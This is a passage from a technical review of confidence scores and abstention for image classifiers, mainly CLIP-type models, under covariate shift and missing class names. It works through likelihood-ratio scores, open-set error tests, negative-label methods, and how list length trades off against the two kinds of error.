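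The last premise is that the remaining errors come from changed appearance and not from names that the model confuses. The paper's own results count against this. Heng and Soh report that their CLIP model labels 80.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, while their AURC and NAURC figures imply about 84%. Either way, the model gets at least 15% of these photographs wrong, even though every true class is on the list. The implied error rate is only 5 or 6% on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The two tests differ in their classes as well as in the length of the list, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer names, but it does show that changed appearance isn't always the main source of error.

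### The ratio of right to wrong answers

Heng and Soh treat abstention as a choice between two hypotheses, that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The best possible confidence score is then the likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, published in 1933. A selector can err by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. According to the lemma, among all selectors that reject the same fraction of right answers, the one that accepts the inputs with the highest ratios accepts the smallest fraction of wrong answers.

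In this invented example, a classifier answers 1,000 inputs and gets 800 right.

| Image | Right | Wrong | p_c | p_w | Ratio | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 400 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 98% |
| slightly blurred | 240 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 89% |
| badly blurred | 120 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 67% |
| barely recognisable | 40 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 29% |

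A selector with a threshold of 1 accepts the first two rows. It rejects 20% of the right answers and accepts 20% of the wrong ones, so its coverage is 68% and its selective risk is 40 / 680, or 5.9%.

The lemma compares selectors that reject equally many right answers, but its result also holds at equal coverage, which is how a risk-coverage curve compares them. Suppose another selector had the same coverage as the ratio rule and a lower selective risk. It would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Lowering the ratio rule's threshold until it accepted equally many right answers could not reduce the number of wrong answers it accepted, so it would still accept more wrong answers than the other selector, which the lemma rules out.

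The last two columns of the table put the images in the same order. Bayes' rule explains why:

chance right / chance wrong = [a / (1 − a)] × p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Here, a is the classifier's overall accuracy, so the factor in brackets is the same for every input (4 in the example). The optimal selector rejects the answers most likely to be wrong.

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) had already derived the same rule for deciding whether to trust a prediction, although Heng and Soh say they are the first to define optimal selective classification through such a test. *DOCTOR* also rewrote the rule in terms of the chance of error, which it estimated from the softmax values alone. One of its two scores uses the largest value, and the other uses the sum of the squares of all the values. Heng and Soh's main practical addition is to estimate the ratio from distances between images.

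The ratio doesn't distinguish between the two shifts, because it depends only on whether an answer is right. However, a ratio learned from old data should be more reliable under covariate shift than under semantic shift. If only the mix of inputs changes and each input keeps its correct label, the classifier's chance of being right about a given input stays the same, and so does the optimal order. Inputs from unlisted classes can change that order. If half of the images that look like x now show an animal that isn't on the list, the chance of a right answer for x halves. This reasoning applies to the exact ratio, but an estimate of it can be poor for sketches if the training data contain only photographs.

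### When softmax and the margin give the optimal order

If the maximum softmax probability s₁ of every image equals the true probability that its answer is right, then the ratio is proportional to s₁ / (1 − s₁). This rises with s₁, so ranking images by s₁ is optimal.

Heng and Soh state a weaker condition in their theorem, that the classifier is calibrated. Calibration requires only that, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A classifier could meet this condition by giving every answer a confidence of 0.8 and getting 80% of them right, but its scores would not rank the images at all. The theorem therefore needs probabilities that are correct for individual images, not just on average. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's finding that calibration by itself does little to improve the ranking.

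For the margin, let s₂ be the second-largest softmax value and L the sum of all the smaller ones. The margin is the logarithm of s₁ / s₂, and

s₁ / s₂ = [s₁ / (1 − s₁)] × (1 + L / s₂)

With two classes, L is 0 and the margin gives exactly the same order as s₁. With more classes, it gives nearly the same order if L is much smaller than s₂. Two invented images show what can happen otherwise:

| Softmax values | s₁ / (1 − s₁) | Margin |
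|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.79 |

If the softmax values are correct, both answers are equally likely to be right, but the margin ranks the second far above the first. Heng and Soh defend their assumption by pointing out that the true class is usually among a good ImageNet classifier's top five guesses. The second image would also meet this condition, since all its probability lies within five classes. A longer list with many similar names would probably make L larger, so the assumption becomes harder to defend in the setting they care about.

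Their better argument for the margin is the practical one that Liang and colleagues also give, that rescaling the logits doesn't change its ranking.

### Distances to right and wrong answers

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can be misleading, because a new image may resemble training images that the classifier got wrong. Heng and Soh therefore measure the distance to images it got right and the distance to images it got wrong, and take the difference.

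The first of their scores, Δ-MDS, modifies the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training images and record each image's features.
2. Separate the images it got right from those it got wrong.
3. In each group, compute the average features of every true class and one measure of spread that all classes share.
4. For a new image, find the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average in each group.
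5. Subtract the distance to the "right" group from the distance to the "wrong" group.

Suppose a single feature centres on 0 for right answers and 3 for wrong ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The score is the squared distance from the wrong centre minus the squared distance from the right one, so an image at 1 scores 4 − 1 = 3 and an image at 2 scores 1 − 4 = −3. If each group follows a normal distribution, this score equals twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus a constant, so ranking images by it is optimal. The proof uses one normal distribution for each group, but the actual score uses the nearest of up to 1,000 class averages, so with many classes the ranking is at best approximately optimal.

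The second score, Δ-KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It keeps the features of all right answers in one collection and those of all wrong answers in another. For a new image, it finds the distances u₁, …, u_k to the k nearest right answers and v₁, …, v_k to the k nearest wrong ones. The score is

Δ-KNN = average of ln(v_i) − average of ln(u_i)

An image that is 0.5 from each of its nearest right answers and 1.0 from each of its nearest wrong ones scores ln 2, or 0.69. The logarithms come from a standard way to estimate density. If the k-th neighbour is at distance r, the density is roughly k divided by the product of the collection's size and the volume of a ball of radius r. In d dimensions this volume grows as r to the power d, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is d times the difference in log distances, plus a constant.

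The proof that this ordering is optimal assumes unlimited data and a k that grows without limit while becoming a vanishing fraction of each collection. Heng and Soh, who use k = 25, acknowledge that real datasets may not meet these conditions. Averaging over all 25 neighbours rather than using only the 25th lowered the mean NAURC for CLIP slightly, from 0.233 to 0.225.

Finally, they add a score based on logits:

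combined score = distance score + λ × margin

The constant λ balances the sizes of the two parts and, for Δ-KNN with the margin, is 10 for CLIP and 0.5 for EVA. According to a lemma in the paper, the sum is optimal if both parts are, but the lemma assumes that the true densities are products of the densities behind the two scores. Without such an assumption, two scores that were each optimal for the same inputs would rank them identically, and adding the scores would not change the ranking. So if the sum is an improvement, at least one of the parts was not optimal by itself.

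Both distance scores need labelled images, which CLIP does not need for classification. If a user adds "okapi" to the list but has no pictures of okapis, the model and the margin can both use the new name immediately, but Δ-MDS has no class average for okapis. Δ-KNN can still produce a score, but neither of its collections contains an okapi. Some of the model's answers on the training images may also change to "okapi", so the user has to sort those images into right and wrong again. The scores that do best in the experiments are therefore harder to use with the adjustable lists that motivate the paper.

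### Results with CLIP, EVA and ResNet-50

Heng and Soh tested a vision-language model, DFN CLIP, and two conventional image classifiers, EVA and ResNet-50. DFN CLIP is a large CLIP-type model whose developers used another network to filter its training data. Each altered test set also includes the ordinary ImageNet images, as in the tests by Liang and colleagues. For ImageNet-C, Heng and Soh used only the strongest corruptions and gave blur, digital effects, noise and weather equal weight.

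For CLIP, they put each class name into the phrase "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo of a …". They reasoned that CLIP should be less confident about sketches and corrupted images, where it makes more errors, and found that this wording improved the scores slightly. Their workshop paper *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) has a similar idea and uses CLIP to detect changes in appearance.

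The table gives the mean NAURC over the four test sets that need all 1,000 names: ordinary ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C.

| Score | DFN CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 |
| Margin | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.619 | 0.284 | 0.977 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.567 | 0.282 | 0.940 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 |
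| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 |
| Δ-MDS with margin | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
| Δ-KNN with margin | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 |

Comparing right and wrong answers clearly improves the distance scores. For CLIP, it cuts the NAURC of both by more than half. But the new scores don't always beat the margin on their own, and for ResNet-50 they are much worse. One possible reason is that ResNet-50 was trained on the same images used to build the collections of right and wrong answers, so its errors on them may not be typical of its errors on new images.

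The combined scores have the lowest mean NAURC for every classifier. Compared with the margin alone, the best combination lowers the NAURC by 22% for CLIP, 9% for EVA and 6% for ResNet-50. But on ImageNet-Sketch, plain softmax was the best score for ResNet-50, with an NAURC of 0.196 compared with 0.215 for the better combination.

Δ-KNN and the margin, which form the best combination, seem to use different information. On ordinary ImageNet images, combining them gave CLIP an NAURC of 0.187. Combining the two distance scores gave 0.235, and combining softmax with the margin gave 0.245, about the same as the margin alone.

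Softmax may do badly for CLIP partly because of the scale of the logits. Heng and Soh describe CLIP's logits as plain products of the image and text vectors and apply softmax at a temperature of 1. CLIP models normally multiply these products by a constant of about 100. Without that constant, the softmax values for 1,000 names are nearly equal, and how images rank by their highest softmax value depends on how far the best match exceeds the average match, not the second-best one. Two results are consistent with this explanation. On ordinary ImageNet images, softmax and the maximum logit have the same NAURC, 0.542. Energy, which at that scale mostly measures the average match over all the names, has a mean NAURC of 1.09 over the four sets, which is worse than random. If this explanation is right, a different temperature would close some of the gap between softmax and the margin.

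In a further test, the researchers trained DistilBERT, a language model, to classify product reviews and tested it on reviews by new users. Softmax beat the margin (0.401 against 0.410, where lower is better), and Δ-MDS with softmax was best at 0.387. Adding the distance score again gave a small gain for a conventionally trained classifier.

The paper mistakenly compares CLIP and EVA using averages over different test sets. EVA's best AURC (times 100) of 3.86 is a mean over four test sets, while CLIP's 5.01 is a mean over seven, including three with shorter label lists. On the same four sets, CLIP's figure is 6.43. The NAURC comparison has the same problem, with 0.157 for EVA set against 0.163 for CLIP when the matching figure is 0.187. Both corrections widen EVA's lead, so the conclusion that EVA is the better choice for these sets still holds.

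### The same scores with unlisted classes

Heng and Soh also mixed ordinary ImageNet images with four collections from unlisted classes: ImageNet-O, plant photographs from iNaturalist, and the scene collections SUN and Places. The mean NAURC for CLIP was 0.336 with softmax, 0.245 with the margin, and 0.182 with Δ-KNN and the margin combined. The combined score therefore also helps under semantic shift, although the paper presents it as a method for covariate shift.

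The individual results, for CLIP with Δ-KNN and the margin, show why the small gap between 0.182 and the mean of 0.187 on the four covariate sets doesn't mean that semantic shift is easier to handle. The last column isn't in the paper but is calculated from its figures. The formula for NAURC has two unknowns, the error rate and the ideal AURC, so the published results for two scores on the same test set are enough to find both.

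| Test set | AURC × 100 | NAURC | Implied error rate without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | 3.98 | 0.187 | 16% |
| with ImageNetV2 | 4.36 | 0.190 | 17% |
| with ImageNet-Sketch | 6.13 | 0.196 | 21% |
| with ImageNet-C | 11.3 | 0.175 | 33% |
| with ImageNet-O | 5.20 | 0.194 | 19% |
| with iNaturalist | 8.60 | 0.148 | 30% |
| with SUN | 9.69 | 0.192 | 30% |
| with Places | 9.76 | 0.195 | 30% |

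The order of the two means reverses under AURC, which averages 6.43 for the covariate sets, one of which contains no shift, and 8.31 for the semantic sets. NAURC corrects for the error rate, so it doesn't measure how much damage a shift does. Adding the iNaturalist plants almost doubles the error rate, but it lowers the NAURC from 0.187 to 0.148 because the selector rejects most of the plants more easily than CLIP's ordinary mistakes. With softmax, the NAURC falls even more, from 0.542 to 0.273. The AURC still rises from 9.08 to 11.7, so a user gets more wrong answers although the ranking looks better.

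The means also depend on how many images each collection contributes. Judging by the error rates, unlisted classes make up about 17% of the mixture with iNaturalist but only about 4% of the one with ImageNet-O. Roughly four fifths of the errors in the ImageNet-O mixture are on ordinary ImageNet images, so its NAURC is a poor measure of performance on unlisted classes. Replacing the iNaturalist plants with another set of scenes would change the semantic mean by about 0.01, twice the difference between the two means. Classes that closely resemble listed ones might change it more, since Noda and colleagues found these much harder to detect.

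The results for EVA contain another inconsistency. With ImageNet-O in the mixture, adding the margin to Δ-MDS lowers the AURC from 3.49 to 3.37, yet the reported NAURC rises from 0.177 to 0.202. This is impossible for one classifier on one test set, because NAURC always rises and falls with AURC. The reported semantic mean for this combination is 0.176, which is higher than EVA's covariate mean of 0.157, but a semantic mean calculated from the AURC figures would be lower, at about 0.138. We therefore can't tell from EVA's results which shift is harder either.

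An earlier version of the same table also printed identical results for CLIP and EVA with SIRC. The latest version keeps CLIP's mean of 1.05 and gives 0.297 for EVA. The error affected only a baseline, not the new scores.

### A claim about lists, tested with fixed lists

None of these experiments tests whether covariate shift matters most when the label list is large and adjustable. The longest list has 1,000 names, the same number as a conventional ImageNet classifier, while ClusterMine starts from about 79,000 words. The CLIP tests with shorter lists also use different images, so their results can't separate the effect of list length from the effect of the images.

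The design also determines in advance which shift occurs. In the covariate tests, the researchers chose the images and names to match, so every true class is on the list. In the semantic tests, they kept the list at the 1,000 ImageNet names and did not add the missing plants or scenes. Adding them would have been a natural test of the argument's first two steps. If CLIP then labelled most of the plants correctly, an adjustable list would have solved the problem. If it confused the plants with one another, the semantic shift would have become errors among listed classes, even though the pictures looked the same.

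A test of the whole claim would use the same stream of images throughout, gradually lengthen the list, and count the accepted errors caused by unlisted classes, changed appearance and confused names at the same coverage. The stream would also need to resemble real use, because researchers can produce almost any result by choosing how many images from unlisted classes to include. Heng and Soh give no figures on how often users' lists omit the true class or how quickly users add missing names.

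The claim is most plausible when the user controls which inputs reach the classifier. For example, a museum sorting scans of its own catalogued collection can write a nearly complete list of labels, though the scans may still differ greatly from web photographs in lighting and style. A museum that lets visitors submit photographs of anything they find can use the same model and edit the list just as freely, but it can't know in advance which labels it will need.

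## The view that any finite label list still leaves classes out

The museum that accepts visitors' photographs has a problem that more training data can't solve, because the model can only answer with names from the museum's list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) bases a new definition of "open-set" on this limit. Researchers had used the term for tests that include classes missing from the training data. The paper uses it for tests that include classes missing from the list of names, which matches the definition of semantic shift used here.

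A list of every possible class would eliminate semantic shift in theory. Some researchers doubt that it would work in practice, because the classifiers they tested did worse as the list grew.

### Two runs for every image

To get images that certainly belong to unlisted classes, Miller and colleagues ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice:

1. In the first run, the list has all 1,000 names. They keep the right answers and their confidence scores.
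2. In the second run, they delete the image's true class and leave the other 999 names. Every answer is now wrong, so they call it an open-set error.

A good selector gives the right answers from the first run higher scores than the errors from the second. Recall is the fraction of right answers that the selector accepts, and precision is the fraction of accepted answers that are right. Neither measure counts wrong answers from the first run.

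The table gives the results for six models in per cent. The score is the softmax probability, except for SigLIP, which uses a sigmoid to score each name separately.

| Classifier | Accuracy with full list | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 46.2 | 3.4 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 48.1 | 8.3 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 52.8 | 5.0 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 52.1 | 2.2 |
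| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 54.7 | 10.5 |

Entropy did slightly better for most models and gave the best results overall, 58.4% precision and 11.1% recall, both with LanguageBind. A user who wants to keep nearly all the right answers therefore also gets roughly one open-set error for each one. Reaching 95% precision means losing almost nine in ten right answers, even with the best model.

The definition doesn't depend on a model's age, but the figures come from models that date from 2021 to 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The more accurate classifiers tended to separate right answers from open-set errors better, which suggests that newer models would score higher.

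Raw cosine similarity between the image and the chosen name was a worse score than softmax for every model that had both. With CLIP, its AUROC was 72.2, against 79.7 for softmax, and at 95% precision it kept only 0.1% of the right answers. Miller and colleagues conclude that comparing a name with its competitors helps. Softmax makes this comparison and also cancels the image-only term that raw similarity retains. In the earlier invented example, deleting "zebra" raised the softmax value of the wrong answer, but the results suggest that the remaining names more often fit about equally badly, which lowers that value.

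### How much depends on the share of unlisted images

Both runs use the same number of images, so half of all inputs come from unlisted classes. Precision depends heavily on this share. At 95% recall, CLIP's figures imply that the selector accepts about 69% of the second-run answers. If only a tenth of the inputs came from unlisted classes, the same threshold would give a precision of about 89% instead of 46%. The selector would also accept about 13,600 in-list errors from the first run, compared with 3,800 open-set errors. The two error counts would be equal if about 28% of inputs came from unlisted classes.

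Some errors in the second run also have little to do with the missing name. With the full list, CLIP mislabelled 18,977 images because another name scored higher than the true one. Deleting the true name doesn't change those answers, so 38% of CLIP's open-set errors also occurred with the full list. For LanguageBind, the figure is 22%.

Miller and colleagues report that softmax works less well against open-set errors than against in-list ones, but much of the difference in precision arises because there are more open-set errors. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers, CLIP accepts 71% of its in-list errors and slightly fewer, 69%, of its second-run answers. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of errors, is 80.7 for in-list errors and 79.7 for open-set ones. For SigLIP, open-set errors are clearly easier to detect, with an AUROC of 81.0 against 70.2 for in-list errors.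 A missing name therefore causes additional errors, but over the whole ranking they aren't much harder to catch than in-list errors.

They also tested seven object detectors, which locate and label each object in a picture. For the second run, they removed the names of all the labelled objects in the picture. On 4,952 photographs, the detectors produced between 113,000 and almost 1.5 million false detections, even though most already had a "background" option for unlisted things. At 95% recall, at most 22% of the accepted detections were right. At 95% precision, the best detector kept 48.5% of its right detections, far more than any classifier. The detectors often gave low confidence to right answers, whereas the classifiers' main weakness was high confidence in wrong ones.

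### Adding related names to the list

In another experiment, Miller and colleagues lengthened the ImageNet list step by step with names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific terms. They chose names at the ends of branches that shared a grandparent with an ImageNet class but not a parent, so that the new names were related to the old ones, but not so closely that both could easily describe the same image. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

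Accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve both fell as the list grew. The paper plots these declines, but its text gives no figures for them or for the number of names. Miller and colleagues conclude that using a whole vocabulary of nouns may not be a feasible way to avoid the open-set problem.

The experiment measures the errors that extra names cause but not their main benefit, which is correct answers on images of the added classes. The test images all came from the original 1,000 classes, so a new name could replace a right answer with a wrong one but could never correct a mistake. In the second run, the true class was never on the list, however long it became, so all 50,000 answers were wrong. Someone who adds "okapi" to a list expects pictures of okapis, so the test would need images of the added classes to show whether the gain on them outweighs the losses elsewhere.

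### Random words as rejection classes

Extra names can also help a selector abstain. The user adds names that are never valid answers, and the selector rejects any image that matches one of them best. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", and random vectors with the same mean and spread as the vectors of the real names. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in per cent, then the number of remaining open-set errors.

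| Classifier | No extra names | 2,500 random words | 2,500 random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 / 50,000 | 57.3 / 35,092 | 58.6 / 40,497 |
| CoCa | 63.4 / 50,000 | 58.2 / 34,360 | 63.4 / 49,866 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 / 50,000 | 68.4 / 22,872 | 71.9 / 33,349 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 / 50,000 | 69.0 / 26,110 | 21.1 / 2,258 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 / 50,000 | 69.1 / 21,230 | 78.4 / 49,032 |

Random words removed between 30% and 58% of the open-set errors in these five models and lowered accuracy by five to nine points. Random vectors had unpredictable effects. They did almost nothing for CoCa and LanguageBind, but SigLIP assigned most images from the listed classes to them too.

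Whether adding the random words is worthwhile again depends on the share of unlisted inputs. With ImageBind, the words prevented 27,000 open-set errors but lost about 4,200 right answers. If a tenth of the inputs were unlisted, they would prevent only about 3,000 open-set errors for the same loss, though they would probably also catch some in-list errors. With CLIP and ALIGN, the words mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold could have rejected without them.

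### Ten thousand real words

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use real words instead. This is NegLabel, the method that Noda and colleagues and Adaloglou and colleagues later included in their comparisons. It works as follows:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates.
2. Measure how far each candidate's text vector is from the vectors of the listed names. The distance that counts is the one at the 5th percentile, which for 1,000 names is roughly the distance to the 50th closest.
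3. Keep the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances as negative labels.
4. Compare the image with both sets of names.

The score has the same form as ClusterMine's, with the negative labels as the unknown words:

S = Σ exp(cos(image, listed name) / τ) / [Σ exp(cos(image, listed name) / τ) + Σ exp(cos(image, negative label) / τ)]

The first two sums run over the listed names and the last over the negative labels. The constant τ is 0.01, which magnifies the small differences between CLIP's similarity scores.

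With so many negative labels, some will match an image from a listed class by accident. NegLabel therefore divides them into 100 groups, calculates S for each group and averages the results. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own class name, 0.30 to one negative label by accident and 0.20 to the other 9,999, while the other listed names contribute nothing. S is 0.41 if all the negative labels go into a single sum. With 100 groups, the accidental match affects only one group, and the average is 0.99. In the experiments, grouping raised the average AUROC only from 93.8 to 94.2.

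Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many labels with a simplified model that counts how many negative labels match an image. If each label matches a listed image with probability 1% and an unlisted one with probability 2%, then 100 labels give average counts of 1 and 2, and random variation hides the difference. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14, so the two groups hardly overlap. Jiang and colleagues assume that the labels are independent and that each one is more likely to match an unlisted image. Both assumptions become less accurate as the selection reaches words that repeat earlier ones or lie closer to the list.

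The next table shows the AUROC with ImageNet's classes as the label list, averaged over four sets of images from unlisted classes: iNaturalist plants, two scene collections, and textures.

| Negative labels | Chosen by distance | Chosen at random from WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2 | 90.3 |
| 200 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 5,000 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| 20,000 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
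| 50,000 | 92.7 | 92.2 |

The 100 most distant words are almost useless because they are far from images of both listed and unlisted classes. Results are best at 10,000 words and then decline, since each additional word is closer to the listed names. The best number depends on the unlisted classes. It was 2,000 for the plants and 10,000 for the scenes and textures, so a user who doesn't know which unlisted classes will appear can't tune it in advance.

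At the threshold that accepts 95% of listed images, NegLabel accepted an average of 25% of the unlisted ones, compared with 44% for MCM, the softmax baseline. NegLabel's rate was 2% for plants but 44% for textures. Its average AUROC fell to 88.2, below MCM's 90.8, when its words came from English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet.

### Where negative labels fail

Unlisted classes that resemble listed ones are harder to detect. NegLabel selects words that are far from the listed names, so it may have no good match for a dog breed that is missing from a list of dog breeds. On ImageNet-X, where Noda and colleagues tested such cases, it did slightly worse than MCM. Jiang and colleagues also tested similar classes and found NegLabel ahead of MCM, but most of their tests used lists of only 10 or 20 names, where both methods scored above 98.

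*NegRefine* (2025) describes two faults in how negative labels are chosen. First, a negative label can be a more specific name for a listed class, and CLIP tends to give specific names a higher similarity than general ones. If "daisy" is on the list and "oxeye daisy" is a negative label, a picture of a daisy may match the negative label better, and the selector then rejects an image it should accept. The percentile rule doesn't prevent this, because it ignores the closest listed names and so admits a word that is near only one of them. Second, the selection picks too many of the names of people, places and organisations that are common in WordNet.

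NegLabel also does little to catch errors between listed classes. Its score adds up the similarities to all listed names, so an image that fits "husky" and "malamute" equally well can get a high S even if the classifier chooses the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues intended this, because it stops confusion between listed classes from looking like semantic shift. It also makes the method robust to changes in appearance. With ImageNet-Sketch as the images of the listed classes, NegLabel had an AUROC of 93.6 and MCM 82.3. But in selective classification, the selector should reject the misclassified image, so it needs a second score that compares the listed names with one another.

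### Adjusting for frequent answers

Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, include such a comparison. Their score is

p₁ × p₂ / p₀

where p₁ is the maximum softmax probability over the listed names, and p₂ is the same ratio as S, without the groups. The last quantity, p₀, is the fraction of earlier inputs that received the same label. They reason that unlisted images tend to collect under certain names, so an unusually frequent answer deserves less trust. Their negative labels are the 5,000 words farthest from the list and the 5,000 nearest to it, which they include to cover similar unlisted classes.

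On the same four sets, the average AUROC was 95.3, about a point above NegLabel. Most of this performance comes from p₀, as averages of their results show:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| p₁ × p₂ | 90.2 |
| p₁ / p₀ (no negative labels) | 94.5 |
| p₁ × p₂ / p₀, farthest words only | 94.7 |
| p₁ × p₂ / p₀, nearest words only | 95.1 |
| p₁ × p₂ / p₀, both | 95.3 |

Counting past answers thus helped more than adding 10,000 words. But the count works well partly because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of every class. If half of a wildlife camera's pictures show zebras, p₀ for "zebra" approaches 0.5, while a class that makes up 0.1% of the pictures has a p₀ of 0.001. With equal p₁ and p₂, the score for "zebra" is 500 times lower than the rare class's, although "zebra" is more often the right answer. The score may therefore fail under label shift, which Fu and colleagues didn't test.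 It also depends on the order of the inputs. The average AUROC was 94.6 when all listed images came first and 96.0 when all unlisted images came first.

### Training with names missing

An incomplete list can do lasting damage if a user trains the model with it. CLIP users often have many unlabelled images. In a common kind of adaptation, the model labels these images itself, selects its most confident answers for each name, and adjusts its prompt to fit them. If "okapi" is missing from the list, the model may label okapis as zebras and then train on that wrong label. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* measures the effect by withholding some names during training and restoring the full list for the test. The table gives accuracy over all classes, in per cent, averaged over eight datasets.

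| Method | 20% of names missing | 30% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| FPL (trains on the most confident answers) | 55.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| GRIP (repeats this with more and more images) | 52.5 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| M-Tuning (adds unrelated words in training) | 56.1 | 55.2 | 54.3 |
| Adding WordNet words that match the images | 54.4 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
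| Label space reconstruction | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.1 |

With 40% of the class names missing, every method except the last made the model less accurate than it was without adaptation. GRIP, which repeatedly trains the model on its own answers, lowered accuracy by about six points.

A user can add a missing name later to an unadapted CLIP model, since its networks haven't changed, but this may not be enough for an adapted model. In this experiment, most of the adapted models did worse than the original even though the test list included every name. The user would have to train again with the longer list.

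Label space reconstruction tries to prevent the damage by looking for missing classes in the unlabelled images. A small network translates each image into a made-up sequence of word vectors, which CLIP's text network then encodes. The method groups these encodings into twice as many clusters as there are names, discards very small clusters, and trains with the rest as additional classes. The clusters covered between 65% and 92% of the missing classes on the four datasets for which the paper reports coverage. With 40% of the names missing, the extra training objective raised average accuracy on the missing classes across six datasets from 54.2% to 57.6%.

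Matching WordNet words to the images was a poor substitute. The paper explains that such words may describe broad concepts or shared attributes and so fail to distinguish classes. All of these results concern accuracy with the names restored, so they don't show how well a selector would reject okapis while "okapi" is still missing.

### Newer models

Models that generate text can name an object without a list, but tests often convert their answers to labels from a fixed list. In one of the three tasks in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the model answers freely, and a text encoder then replaces its answer with the closest class name in the dataset. The other two tasks offer either four choices, always including the right one, or all 1,000 class names. None of the three tasks gives a model credit for recognising that the right name is missing from the list.

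*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) asked models about pictures of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food, but removed the right answer and offered "None of the above". When the other options described the object without naming its class, the models chose "None of the above" only 3% to 33.5% of the time.

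Part of this failure may come from the length of the options. The same study found that models tend to choose long answers, and that accuracy dropped by 2 to 38 percentage points when the right answer was shorter than the wrong ones. "None of the above" is much shorter than a description of a bird's plumage, so a model may fail to choose it for that reason alone. The open models in the study, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters, are also well behind the best systems of late 2026.

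*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 37 CLIP-style models released up to 2025 on 560 concepts, including recent things, fictional objects and items from particular cultures. It counts a concept as recognised if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold, set for each model so that only about 5% of unrelated images exceed it for any of the names. The best recognition rate was 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 images and 59.6% on a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% for 2021 models to 48.4% for 2022 models, but only to 52.4% for 2025 models. On the full set, the average fell from 74.6% for 2024 models to 72.5% for 2025 models.

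Adding a name to the list may therefore not be enough, even with a recent model. But the test uses raw cosine similarity, which did worst in Miller and colleagues' experiments, and does not require the model to choose between names. The classifier would still correctly label an image that falls below the threshold if the image matches its own name better than any other on the list.

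## What happens to errors as the label list grows

A longer label list lets a classifier label more inputs correctly, but it also offers more wrong names to choose from. Heng and Soh emphasise the gain, and Miller and colleagues the loss. Two quantities are enough to compare them: the list completeness q, which is the probability that an input's true class is on the list, and the accuracy a on inputs whose true class is listed. If the classifier answers everything, then as fractions of all inputs

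missing-class errors = 1 − q

in-list errors = q × (1 − a)

right answers = q × a

The two kinds of error are equally common when 1 − q = q × (1 − a), which means q = 1 / (2 − a). The table applies this to three invented lists.

| List | q | a | Missing-class errors | In-list errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.75 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
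| Long | 0.98 | 0.65 | 2% | 34% | 64% |

The share of right answers rises from row to row, although accuracy on the listed classes falls by 25 points. For a classifier that answers everything, extending the list helps as long as q × a goes up. A selector changes the mix of errors if it rejects one kind more readily than the other. Miller and colleagues' results imply that both kinds are about equally hard to reject with CLIP's softmax score, so the mix of errors among accepted answers would stay roughly the same.

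How quickly q rises depends on how common the added classes are. Suppose a camera records objects from 10,000 classes, and the second most common class appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The ten most common classes then account for 30% of inputs, the top 100 for 53% and the top 1,000 for 76%. Going from 100 names to 1,000 would increase the share of all inputs labeled correctly unless accuracy on listed classes fell from 90% to below 62%. Even with 1,000 names, almost a quarter of the inputs would belong to classes that are not on the list.

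*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* describes incomplete lists by their omission ratio, the fraction of class names left out. The ratio equals 1 − q only if all classes are equally common. In the camera example, the 1,000-name list has an omission ratio of 90%, while 1 − q is 24%.

### Errors without any shift

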